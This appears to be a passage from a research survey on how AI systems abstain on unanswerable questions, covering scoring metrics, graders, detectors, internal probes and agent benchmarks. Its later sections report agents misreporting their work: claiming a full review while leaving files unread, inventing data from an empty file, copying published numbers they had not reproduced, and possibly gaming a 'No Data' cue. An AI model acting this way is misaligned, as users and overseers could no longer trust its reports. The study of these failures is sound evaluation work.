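The set-up with the hint scores lower than the one without it under the published weights, but higher when answerable and unanswerable questions are weighted equally. The two tie when unanswerable questions get a weight of 0.38. The right weights can't be determined from the data. When half the test questions are unanswerable, using weights of 0.7 for answerable questions and 0.3 for unanswerable ones amounts to assuming that 30% of real questions are unanswerable and that all errors are equally serious.

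Weights also can't replace a penalty for wrong answers. In Tan and colleagues' accuracy metric, a wrong answer and an abstention on an answerable question both score zero, so an agent gains nothing by abstaining when it would have answered wrongly. With a penalty, the abstention scores higher than the wrong answer.

"Reliability Score" is another name shared by metrics with different formulas. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) criticises one such metric for giving credit for wrong answers to unanswerable questions. TrustSQL's Reliability Score gives no credit for those answers.

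### From a balanced test to real use

Half of the questions in PremiseSQL are flawed, but a company's data agent may get a much smaller share of flawed ones. If the questions themselves are similar, this difference barely affects how often the agent answers or abstains on each kind of question, but it greatly affects how far a user can trust an abstention.

Under the Implicit prompt, the 16 models together called a question invalid 25,119 times. Of these verdicts, 20,100 concerned flawed questions and 5,019 concerned sound ones, so 80% were right. In other words, the models called about 70% of the flawed questions and 17% of the sound ones invalid. Now suppose that users ask 1,000 questions and 100 are flawed:

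- The models call 70 of the 100 flawed questions invalid.
- They also call about 157 of the 900 sound questions invalid.
- Only 70 of the 227 verdicts, or 31%, are right.

In general, if a share q of real questions is flawed and a model calls a share r of the flawed questions and a share f of the sound ones invalid, the share of right verdicts is

rq / (rq + f(1 − q)).

| Share of real questions that are flawed | "Invalid" verdicts that are right |
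|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 5% | 17% |

Models differ widely from the average. If 10% of questions were flawed, roughly 89% of Gemini's "invalid" verdicts would be right, but only 15% of DeepSeek V3.2's. These estimates assume that a model calls a question invalid whenever it recognises a flaw. The difference is mostly due to false abstentions, since Gemini called 1% of sound questions invalid and DeepSeek called 56% invalid. When flawed questions are rare, a small reduction in false abstentions improves users' trust more than a large improvement in detecting flaws.

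The same problem affects other uses of AI checkers. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models detect invalid citations. When 30% of the citations are invalid, 71.6% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags are correct, but when 0.5% of the citations are invalid, only 2.9% of its flags are correct. The four tools compared rank in the same order whatever the proportion of invalid citations, because at any given proportion the share of correct flags depends only on a tool's ratio r/f.

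However, the ranking of models by combined score can depend on the share of flawed questions. Qwen3.5-35B has a slightly better average than Gemini when half of the questions are flawed. If a builder weights the two columns by the real proportions, Gemini scores higher when fewer than 43% of the questions are flawed.

Song and colleagues reweighted their scores this way because only 3% of their questions are unanswerable, compared with 20% to 33% in other parts of their source benchmark. With a penalty of 1, their system's lead over always abstaining fell from 0.21 at 3% unanswerable to 0.16 at 20% and 0.12 at 33%.

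Reweighting assumes that flaws in real questions are as easy to notice as flaws in the test questions, which is doubtful for PremiseSQL. It has equal numbers of nine types of flawed question, and the models recognised only 24% of the ambiguous ones. If 10% of real questions were flawed, all of them ambiguous, only about 13% of the models' "invalid" verdicts would be right. Benchmark builders should estimate the proportion of each type from real questions if they can collect even a few hundred, and otherwise publish results for a range of plausible mixes.

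### Grading abstentions in free text

All of these calculations require someone to decide whether each response is an abstention. This is easy when a system uses a fixed phrase such as "Cannot be determined", but many responses include a statement that information is missing and then an answer anyway. One question in Khoeurn and colleagues' study was about the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service. The system replied that the documents did not state the figure, then described subsidies for ordinary buses in 2019 and 2020.

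They therefore use a keyword rule to sort responses to their Korean policy questions into three groups. A clean refusal contains the phrase "cannot be confirmed" and is shorter than 400 characters. A hedge either contains that phrase and is 400 characters or longer, or contains one of seven other phrases that indicate missing information. Everything else is an answer. The table shows the first run of three systems, with balanced accuracy calculated in two ways.

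| System | 10 unanswerable: refused / hedged / answered | 90 answerable: refused / hedged / answered | Balanced accuracy, hedge = abstention | Balanced accuracy, hedge = answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | 10 / 0 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 72 | 90% | 90% |
| MARO, five stages | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 89 | 94% | 50% |
| MARO with a refusal guard | 7 / 3 / 0 | 11 / 1 / 78 | 93% | 79% |

The five-stage system is the best of the three if a hedge counts as an abstention, but no better than a constant strategy if a hedge counts as an answer. Neither reading is quite fair, because a reader of the bus response learns that the 2024 figure is missing, which is better than getting an invented budget, but may still come away with the wrong number. Counting hedges separately from answers and abstentions avoids this problem. A benchmark builder who needs two categories should decide before the test whether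 an openly labelled substitute is acceptable, and include the rule in the systems' instructions.

In all three runs, the simple retrieval system abstained on every unanswerable question and on about a fifth of the answerable ones. Some of those false abstentions were reasonable. In 10 of the 18 from the first run, the system had retrieved none of the passages marked as evidence, so the retrieved text probably didn't contain the answer, even though the collection did. In the other eight, the system had retrieved at least one of them and still abstained, perhaps because its instructions on refusing were strict.

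Khoeurn and colleagues also asked a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, whether each system had abstained correctly, and compared its verdicts with 80 human verdicts on the unanswerable questions. The judge agreed with people in 45 cases, little better than chance. The keyword rule agreed in 67, but this is weak evidence for the rule. In the responses that people rated, the simple system always refused cleanly and the five-stage system never did, so a rule that only identified the system would have scored the same. The simple system's prompt also dictated the refusal phrase. Nobody checked the boundary between hedges and answers against human judgment.

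The human verdicts had problems too. One reviewer at first rated whether a refusal would be appropriate rather than whether the response had refused, and had to rate those items again. It is safer to ask graders only what the response did and have a program compare that with the answerability label.

It is also hard to decide whether denying a question's premise should count as abstaining. In *DeclineCraft*, Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen3.5 on only 35.1%, but Qwen3.5 denied the premise of most of the others. The benchmark's strict rule doesn't count these denials as abstentions, though denying the premise can be the most useful reply. A more lenient rule would count them, and the choice of rule changes two of the study's findings.

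Judges did far better on PremiseSQL. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 independently graded every response to a flawed question, and two people graded a sample of 2,160 responses. The table shows their agreement as Cohen's kappa.

| What the graders decided | Between the two judges | Judges with people | Between the two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fully the model abstained | 0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.99 |
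| Whether it recognised a flaw | 0.91 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.96 |
| Whether it named the right kind of flaw | 0.86 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.88 |

The reply format is probably the main reason. Each response had a separate field for the query, and an empty field is a clear abstention regardless of the explanation. Agreement fell as the decisions required more interpretation. Both judges also knew the intended flaw and were stronger models than Gemma 4 31B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Each judge graded its own responses as well as the other models', but removing those self-assessments changed the overall averages by less than 0.001.

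Any benchmark would therefore benefit from separate fields for the answer and the explanation. For prose responses, the builder should have people grade a sample that includes plenty of hedged ones, because graders are likely to disagree on those.

### Who decides that an answer is right

The line between right and wrong answers is also uncertain. Exact matching can be too strict, for instance if it rejects 90 when the reference is 90.0. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini recheck the answers that failed an exact match, and the share of results marked correct in one batch rose from 34.6% to 59.9%. Two human raters agreed with each other on 93 of the rechecked answers, and GPT-4o-mini matched them on only 69 of those, though it wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected.

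Comparing results on one database can also be too lenient. Suppose the question is which courses are worth more than 6 credits, and a system writes a query for courses worth 6 or more. If no course in the database is worth exactly 6, the wrong query returns the same rows as the correct one and passes.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured how this affects systems that promise to limit risk. A model writes 50 queries for each question, and a program groups the queries that return the same result. The system answers from the largest group if that group is big enough and otherwise abstains. The program uses half of the questions to set the required size, so that wrong answers should make up at most 10% of all responses on the other half. Abstentions count as responses but not as errors. The "oracle" in the title is whatever decides that a query is wrong.

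Risk was measured with two oracles on 508 questions from a variant of Spider. The first checked each query on the single database supplied with its schema. The second used a test suite with dozens of copies of the database, each filled with different data, and a query had to match the reference on every copy. For the same answers and abstentions, Kwai-AutoSQL-32B's risk was 9.8% with the single database and 20.0% with the suite. Across four models, risk was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher with the suite.

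Two SQL experts often disagreed with the stricter test when they judged the answers of two models without seeing either oracle's verdict. They put the risk at 17.2% for Kwai-AutoSQL-32B, lower than the suite's figure but well above the promised 10%, and at 20.0% for XiYanSQL-QwenCoder-32B, higher than both oracles' figures. They considered only about 36% of the answers the suite rejected to be wrong, along with 15% to 18% of those it accepted. An AI audit attributed most of the suite's other rejections to underspecified questions, faulty reference queries or artificial data that a real database wouldn't contain.

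Penalties magnify this uncertainty. When the verdict on an answer changes from right to wrong, TrustSQL's score for that question falls from 1 to −c, a drop of 1 + c points. With c = 10, reclassifying the answers to 10.2% of the questions this way would lower the overall score by 112 percentage points, more than the 100-point gap between a perfect system and one that scores zero. A builder who uses a high penalty therefore needs particularly reliable verdicts. Running each query on several realistic copies of the database would catch some accidental matches. People should then check a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected answers, because both groups contained many wrong verdicts in Liu and colleagues' study.

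## Comparing ways for a system to detect unanswerable questions

To make a system abstain from unanswerable questions, a developer can add a separate classifier that rejects them before the model writes a query, or have the model label them unanswerable instead of answering. A program can also look for signs of uncertainty in repeated samples, in the model's probabilities or in its internal state. Two detectors can get the same overall score even if one mostly rejects answerable questions by mistake and the other mostly misses unanswerable ones.

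### Several detectors on the same questions

For TrustSQL, Lee and colleagues tested these detectors in 2024:

- **Classifier:** GPT-4o reads the schema, the question and 32 labelled examples, and decides whether the question is feasible. GPT-3.5 then writes queries for the feasible ones. A second version uses SQLCoder, an open model with 7 billion parameters that the researchers trained on TriageSQL, and an older model, T5, writes the queries.
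- **Verdict in the prompt:** GPT-3.5 sees examples of both kinds of question and replies with either a query or "not_answerable".
- **Agreement:** GPT-3.5 writes five queries for each question, and the system answers only if all five agree.
- **Entropy threshold:** As T5 writes a query, it assigns a probability p to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The entropy, −Σ p log p, is high when many tokens seem plausible. The system abstains if the highest entropy anywhere in the query is above a threshold.
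- **Probability threshold:** The system notes the probability of the most likely token at each step and abstains if the lowest of these is too small.

The table shows how often each system abstained on the flight questions and on the Spider questions. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Detector | Flights: unanswerable / answerable | Spider: unanswerable / answerable |
|---|---|---|
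| Classifier, GPT-4o | 99% / 4% | 96% / 27% |
| Classifier, SQLCoder | 79% / 45% | 73% / 5% |
| Verdict in the prompt | 67% / 0.4% | 59% / 0% |
| Agreement of five queries | 98% / 63% | 97% / 94% |
| Entropy threshold | 96% / 61% | 84% / 57% |
| Probability threshold | 95% / 68% | 91% / 72% |

The models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the error patterns partly reflect how the detectors work. The GPT-4o classifier looks nearly perfect on flights but much less so on Spider, perhaps because of the examples it was given. For flights, the answerable examples came from the same database and resembled the question being classified, while for Spider they came from other databases. With examples like those for flights, a classifier can accept a question because it resembles an answerable one, without checking the schema carefully.

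When prompted to judge for itself whether each question was answerable, GPT-3.5 abstained on almost no answerable questions but missed a third or more of the unanswerable ones. This doesn't prove that a separate classifier is better, since the classifier was GPT-4o, a stronger model.

Requiring five identical answers is very strict. If a model writes the right query 90% of the time and its samples are independent, all five are right only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. On Spider, the system answered 29 of 527 answerable questions, so it nearly always abstained.

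Agreement and the two thresholds flag likely errors rather than missing data, which makes their false abstentions hard to judge. Without a detector, T5 wrote correct queries for 275 of the 476 answerable flight questions. With the entropy threshold, it abstained on 290 of the 476; 166 of those abstentions replaced wrong answers and 124 replaced right ones. A benchmark builder can separate the two groups by also running each system with its detector off.

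Thresholds also depend on the method used to set them. Lee and colleagues ranked practice queries by confidence, added a point for each correct query and subtracted one for each wrong query, and put the threshold where the running total stopped rising. They also tested another detector, which measured how far a question's internal representation was from those of the training questions. With that detector, the procedure set such a strict threshold on Spider that the system answered only one of 1,054 questions.

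Some unanswerable questions went undetected even when a classifier was combined with a check of the finished query. When asked for the "average attendance capacity for all the shows", a system returned 1326.4, the average attendance, because the database had an attendance column but none for capacity. On hospital records, the GPT-4o classifier caught 98% of questions about columns borrowed from unrelated databases but only 78% of those about a missing column that resembled an existing one. A benchmark without questions of this second kind will overstate a classifier's accuracy.

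### A probe inside the model

A language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, may contain information about answerability before the model writes anything. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network, called a probe, to detect this. A language model with fixed weights processes the schema and the question, and the probe takes the hidden states from a middle layer and outputs the probability that the question is answerable. The system refuses if this probability is below a threshold.

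The table gives F1 scores for detectors that use Qwen-3-8B, except in the last row. AMBROSIA pairs ambiguous database questions with clear ones, and the company data is a private Chinese benchmark.

| Detector | Company data | AMBROSIA | SQuAD 2.0 | TriageSQL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentRefusal probe | 98.8 | 80.9 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| Simpler trained probe (SAPLMA) | 97.8 | 81.2 | 76.8 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
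| Disagreement among ten samples (semantic entropy) | 72.7 | 58.0 | 82.4 | 66.6 | 70.0 |
| Model rates its own correctness | 68.1 | 60.2 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, asked directly | 97.2 | 70.3 | 87.4 | 77.8 | 83.2 |

The probe is also fast, adding about 2 milliseconds to a single pass through the model, while semantic entropy needs ten passes. However, the comparison favours the probe in two ways. Ren and colleagues trained it on labelled questions from each dataset but gave DeepSeek-Chat only instructions. They also compared sampled SQL queries by syntax, so semantic entropy could treat two equivalent queries as a disagreement, and they acknowledge that this may understate its performance.

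A probe trained and tested on the same benchmark can learn that benchmark's cues, just as a question-only classifier can. AMBROSIA's paired questions make this harder, and on that benchmark the probe scored about 81, slightly below the simpler probe. Testing a trained probe on a benchmark by different authors would help show how much it relies on cues. Ren and colleagues say that their probe currently needs retraining for each new setting. It also needs access to the model's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models.

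The average F1 doesn't show how uneven the probe's errors were on TriageSQL, where it had an accuracy of 85.0%, a precision of 77.2% and a recall of 99.8%. These figures imply that it classified almost every question of one kind correctly but got about 30% of the other kind wrong. A user needs to know whether those errors are invented answers or false abstentions. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the hidden values, had an F1 of 70.4, barely above the 67 for flagging every question in a balanced set.

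### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

A system that detects an ambiguous question still has to ask what the user meant. Sullutrone and colleagues tested this with ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on questions about databases. Each model first classified the question, then talked to a simulated user who knew the intended meaning. The model could ask up to three clarifying questions before it had to write a query or explain what was missing.

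The models classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. When they identified the right type (answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable), they also identified the right subcategory about 90% of the time. Their main difficulty was therefore detecting that a question was unclear.

Giving the models the correct subcategory label instead of their own raised the share of correct queries for ambiguous questions from 53.7% to 64.6% on the BIRD databases. It made no difference for answerable questions. Nearly all of the gain came from ambiguous questions that the models had labeled answerable. The models asked for clarification in 15% of conversations about these questions when they had their own label and in 80% when they had the correct one.

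Two other conditions show how much asking for clarification matters. In one, models had to respond at once, and in the other, they received the user's intended meaning at the start of the conversation. The table shows the share of correct queries for ambiguous questions when models were given the correct subcategory in every case.

| Condition | BIRD databases | Spider databases |
|---|---|---|
| Must respond at once | 20.3% | 24.8% |
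| Can ask for clarification | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| Intended meaning supplied in advance | 72.4% | 84.6% |

When a model asked a relevant question and got a reply, its queries were on average only 2 to 3 points less accurate than when it had the meaning from the start. Most of the remaining loss came from conversations in which the model never asked. How often a model asks can therefore change its ranking. Qwen3.8-Flash wrote fewer correct queries than GPT-OSS and Nemotron when given the meaning, but more than either in conversation, because it asked 96% of the time.

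Classifying questions more accurately doesn't always make an assistant more careful. Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were the best at recognising question types, but when they wrongly labelled an ambiguous question answerable, they asked for clarification in only 0.8% and 3.0% of conversations, respectively. With the correct label, they asked in 89.5% and 59.6% of conversations about the same questions. Both models seem to follow their own labels closely, even when the labels are wrong. Developers who add a classification step should therefore check whether it suppresses useful clarifying questions.

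The simulated user probably makes asking clarifying questions look somewhat more valuable than it is in practice. Unlike the simulated user, real users can get tired of questions, change their minds or give mistaken answers. They might also intend the interpretation that models choose by default, in which case asking would gain them nothing.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

Several studies found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are worse at noticing missing information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions cover general knowledge, maths and science, but none involve databases. For some of the maths problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question.

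Researchers sought to isolate the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less on maths, where reasoning training had improved their accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy on answerable problems but left its abstention rate unchanged or lowered it. The chains of thought often included expressions of uncertainty before a definite final answer.

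Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a general claim, and a judge model with 88% accuracy labelled the abstentions. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs and also found that reasoning models abstained poorly relative to how well they answered. This evidence isn't fully independent, because half of the test questions came from AbstentionBench.

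They also tested people on 24 maths and common-sense questions. Of the 126 participants, 83 passed the attention check, and each judged six questions as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing. People recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models tended to write more when information was missing. Across the four models later used for training, reasoning chains averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones.

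The comparison slightly favors people, who saw examples of both kinds of question and had a button for declining, whereas the models wrote free responses. But the models' prompt included a warning that information might be missing, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The chains of thought usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of the text. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained models to stop soon after that point. If a chain has n sentences and sentence k is the first to identify missing information, the reward is

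0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

If a model mentions the gap in sentence 5 and correctly abstains, it scores 0.63 with a 20-sentence chain and 0.92 with a 6-sentence chain. It could in principle also score higher by mentioning the gap later, but the trained models mostly wrote shorter chains.

Training with this reward made the chains 44% shorter. Tsvilodub and colleagues give the average gain in abstention as 14.7% in their summary and 0.175 in their results. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 0.03. However, rewarding only correct responses, regardless of length, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by about 0.02. Much of the improvement may therefore come from practice on unanswerable questions, which made up about 60% of the training set, rather than from shorter reasoning.

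### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

If a model's chain of thought mentions missing information but the model still gives an answer, it has recognised the problem but failed to abstain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined this in five open reasoning models using maths problems. Their prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models abstained on only 16.9% to 54.2% of the unanswerable problems.

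In some failures, the model invented an answer, once by adding a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. In others, it repeated itself until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest model, did this on 55% of the unanswerable problems. A benchmark that treats a missing answer as an abstention would give the model credit for all of these unfinished responses, so builders should count them separately.

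Liu and colleagues then interrupted the models' reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. For more than half of the problems on which the models had reasoned in circles, at least one interruption produced a correct abstention. The models could often also explain why a problem was unanswerable. These results are suggestive but not conclusive, because the models had many chances to say "I don't know" on each problem, and asking them to explain why a problem is unanswerable tells them that it is.

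Probes usually distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. When Liu and colleagues used a probe to trigger a reminder that information might be missing, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's correct abstentions rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, and its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only a point. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measured detection and final abstention separately. Frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of its underspecified questions, and ordinary reinforcement learning narrowed but did not close the gap between detection and abstention.

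Du and Hu looked for the cause inside 11 models, using impossible maths and code questions, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. They averaged the hidden states for impossible questions, subtracted the average for answerable ones, and removed the variation that answerable questions share. This gave them a direction in the space of hidden states. A question's position along that direction separated impossible from answerable questions with an average score of 0.939, where 0.5 is chance. The signal was already present in models not yet trained to follow instructions.

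They compared this direction with the one that governs refusals of harmful requests. The cosine between the two averaged 0.087, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore do little to make it abstain on impossible ones. But harmfulness and impossibility are different concepts, so a low cosine is unsurprising and doesn't by itself explain why models answer impossible requests.

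Their intervention is stronger evidence. Adding the direction to Mistral-7B's hidden states increased the share of valid questions it treated as invalid by 33 to 35 percentage points more than adding a random direction did. Among impossible questions whose flaw the model had previously pointed out, subtracting the direction increased the share it answered by 38 to 44 points. The effect was less consistent in the other three models, and neither adding nor subtracting the direction worked for Qwen3-14B on maths questions. The effect was also weaker on SQuAD 2.0 questions whose answer is missing from the passage. These are closer to table questions about a missing column than maths questions about an undefined cotangent are.

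### Measuring recognition as well as abstention

Suppose a model recognises a share d of the unanswerable questions and abstains on a share s of those it recognises. If it never abstains on the ones it misses, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions is r = ds. A model that recognises 40% and abstains on all of them has the same rate as one that recognises 80% and abstains on half of them. Scoring only the final answer can't distinguish the two, although the first needs help recognising unanswerable questions and the second may need only a clearer rule about what to do when it recognises one. The final answer is still the right measure of what users get.

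The simplest way to estimate recognition is to give the model a separate field for an explanation. A builder can also ask in a new conversation whether the data determine the answer, but this prompts the model to check and so tends to overestimate recognition. Reading the chain of thought is riskier. When Kirichenko and colleagues included it in the grading, more responses were wrongly counted as abstentions, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself. The builder should also apply the chosen method to the answerable half of each matched pair, since a model that expresses doubt about every question hasn't recognised which ones are unanswerable.

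The studies differ in how directly they apply to tables:

| Finding | Evidence from |
|---|---|
| Classifiers, prompts, agreement and thresholds make different errors (Lee and colleagues) | Databases |
| A trained probe can detect unanswerable questions before the model writes a query (Ren and colleagues) | Databases and text passages |
| Models lose most on ambiguous questions by not asking (Sullutrone and colleagues) | Databases |
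| Reasoning training reduces abstention (Kirichenko and colleagues; Tsvilodub and colleagues) | General knowledge, maths and science |
| Reasoning models can identify a gap and still fail to abstain (Liu and colleagues) | Maths |
| The signal for impossibility is separate from the one for safety refusals (Du and Hu) | Maths and code |

None of these studies tests whether a reasoning model notes in its chain of thought that a column is missing and then ignores the problem. The closest evidence from databases comes from PremiseSQL, where models given no warning sometimes described a problem and wrote a query anyway, but gave no sign of noticing the flaw in about two thirds of cases. On database questions, models may therefore fail more often because they don't recognise the problem than because they ignore it.

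## Testing agents that work with files and tools

A text-to-SQL model usually sees the whole schema in its prompt, but a data agent may get only a question and a folder. It then has to work out which files matter before it can tell whether they hold the answer. This makes abstention harder to test, because the agent may miss data that exist, write code that generates the data it lacks, or find the answer in a document that the benchmark's builder forgot to remove.

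### Missing or not found

Suppose an agent looks for the credits of the Databases course and finds no file about courses. The university may not have supplied one, or the figures may be in a spreadsheet called "offer_final2" that the agent never opened. Let u be the share of tasks whose file really is missing, and d the probability that the agent finds a file that exists. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the file is missing is

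u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − d)).

If 10% of files are missing, the probability that a file an agent can't find is actually missing is 69% for an agent that finds 95% of existing files, but only 18% for one that finds half of them. The second agent would usually be wrong to report that the data don't exist.

Agents that search large collections may be closer to the second case. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes LakeQA, a benchmark over about 40 million documents, where agents fail mainly because they don't find the right datasets. In *SANA*, Wijaya, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents idealised tools for search, planning and analysis to see which step held them back. Search was a major limitation in LakeQA but mattered less in KramaBench, which has a smaller collection. A small folder is therefore a better starting point for a builder who wants to measure abstention rather than search.

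An agent's statement that it checked everything is weak evidence that it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of these runs, depending on the model, agents reported a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

Agents also invent data. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined 1,275 replies from a travel agent that reads flight tables. Five replies, from two conversations, contained entirely invented flights, and in all five the model had never received the table that the user asked about. In *PRBench* (2026), where agents reproduce physics papers, some agents ran into errors and then wrote output files from formulas with fixed constants, which their instructions prohibited. If a benchmark grades only final answers, an invented output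 and an honest report of failure get the same score when neither gives the correct answer, as *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) notes.

### Reproducing published results

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rerun the analyses in 54 published papers from the original data and code. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks, such as reporting a coefficient or naming the group with the highest value in a plot. For 211 of them, Alizadeh and colleagues had run the code three times and got the published result each time. The other 10 need data that are missing from the package, so the right answer is "No Data".

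The researchers removed titles, authors' names and result files from the packages, and blocked web access. They ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) three times each under three conditions. The second condition added a PDF of the original paper, and the third added both the PDF and a "confirmatory" prompt that asked for results close to the published ones. The table gives the published accuracy on the 10 impossible tasks. Accuracy on the other 211 is calculated from the researchers' overall figures.

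| Condition | Claude Code: impossible / other tasks | Codex: impossible / other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% / 93% | 100% / 60% |
| Data, code and PDF | 63.3% / 96% | 90.0% / 64% |
| Data, code, PDF and confirmatory prompt | 70.0% / 95% | 60.0% / 75% |

Without the PDF, both agents recognised every impossible task. With it, they sometimes copied the published number. That number may well be true, but the agent hadn't reproduced it, and Claude Code had been told to answer strictly from the reproduced outputs. The problem didn't show in the overall score because impossible tasks make up less than 5% of the 221 tasks. Claude Code's overall accuracy actually rose from 93.4% to 94.5% when it got the PDF. Some of that rise may also come from copying, since the paper contains the answers to the other 211 tasks.

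The confirmatory prompt came from a fictional principal investigator. It said the agent had given a single best guess in previous runs, and asked it to try other defensible analyses and select the results that "most closely align" with the paper. Compared with the condition that included the PDF but not this prompt, accuracy on the impossible tasks fell from 90.0% to 60.0% for Codex but did not fall for Claude Code, which scored 63.3% before and 70.0% after. Alizadeh and colleagues report a drop from 100% to 70.0% for Claude Code, but the 100% comes from the condition without the PDF, whereas the confirmatory condition included it.

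Ten tasks are too few to show small differences between these figures. Even a perfect score on ten tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 69%. Three runs of ten tasks give 30 responses, so Claude Code's apparent improvement under the confirmatory prompt is only two responses. Codex's fall is nine responses, which could come from as few as three tasks that changed in every run. Claude Code's fall after it received the PDF is 11 responses, so at least four tasks changed. This fall is the most convincing of the changes, partly because its explanation is simple, but its size is very uncertain.

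### The "No Data" clause

The impossible tasks end with an instruction to report only "No Data" if the result was not reproducible "due to lack of data". Alizadeh and colleagues give one example for each of their five task categories, and only the example from the "No Data" category has this clause. If no answerable task has it, an agent could get all ten impossible tasks right by checking whether the instructions contain "No Data".

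However, some answerable tasks include the clause. One paper about cheating in online surveys used a German and an American sample, but its package contains only the German data. One task is to find the proportion of the German sample that cheated on at least one item (0.236), and its partner is to find the same proportion for the American sample ("No Data"). Both tasks include the clause. For a study of sexist comments in teams, an impossible task about emotional synchrony also has an answerable partner, whose answer is 0.133.

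These partners matter because the clause alone doesn't reveal their answers. The agent has to open the files and find out which sample is there. A benchmark with more answerable tasks like these is better at catching an agent that answers "No Data" whenever it sees the clause, but the paper doesn't report how many of its 211 answerable tasks carry it. If such an agent got everything else right, it would score 219 out of 221 if only these two carry the clause, and 10 out of 221 if all of them do. The researchers probably used the clause more widely than the two published pairs show, because a third answerable task with it appears among those they excluded for results that varied between runs. They also don't report how often the agents wrongly answered "No Data", so readers can't tell whether the perfect scores came with false abstentions.

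In the same study, Alizadeh and colleagues checked for leaks by running both agents on 54 social science tasks from CORE-Bench, an older test of reproducing published results that includes titles and authors' names. Both agents scored 100%. When the researchers removed the identifying details, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. The agents may have been using the names to recall or look up results. But Codex, which had completed every task before the edits, failed to complete 16.7% of them afterward, so the edits may have broken some of the code, or the names may have helped Codex repair it.

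### Inventing the missing data

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gives agents research tasks that cannot be completed as asked without misconduct. Seven models attempted each of its 33 scenarios, which cover 11 categories, using the same simple set of tools. Human graders found explicit misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%), and either explicit misconduct or other serious flaws in 34.2%.

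One category covers missing data. In its clearest scenario, the agent has to compare the vibrations of several machines and recommend maintenance, but the sensor file contains nine column headings and no rows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, named four machines, gave their average temperature and speed, and wrote a maintenance schedule.

Yang and colleagues' record of individual runs doesn't support their statement that every model invented data in all three scenarios of this category. They ran each model three times on each scenario, first with prompt instructions that pressed the agent to finish and then without them. The table shows the number of runs in which a model generated synthetic data.

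| Scenario | What the file holds | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine sensors | Column headings only | 18 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Annual forecast of electricity demand | One real week of data | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Ocean temperature and salinity | Station details, but no profile values | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 |

Under pressure, six of the seven models invented data in every run of the sensor and ocean scenarios. GPT-5.2 did not invent data in any of its 18 runs. The electricity scenario is also a different kind of task, because a week of real data supports a limited analysis that an agent can present honestly without inventing data.

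The results depend on an unusually strict prompt, which forbade the agent from stopping because of missing data. The agent had a tool for quitting an unsolvable task, but quitting was described as a "project failure" in the tool's description. Removing the pressure reduced undisclosed fabrication from 13 of 63 runs to 2, but runs with synthetic data fell only from 36 to 35. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining cases to a built-in tendency to complete tasks. That may be right, but the shorter prompt apparently still required a report with figures and main results, which nobody can produce from an empty file without inventing something. A fairer test would let the agent submit a report that says only what is missing.

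Openly labelled synthetic data is also much less harmful than hidden fabrication. An agent might reasonably use simulated rows to show that its code will work once the real data arrive, as long as it draws no conclusions about the machines from them. Yang and colleagues found that agents often mentioned limitations in one part of a report but left unsupported findings in the rest, so a disclaimer alone shouldn't earn credit.

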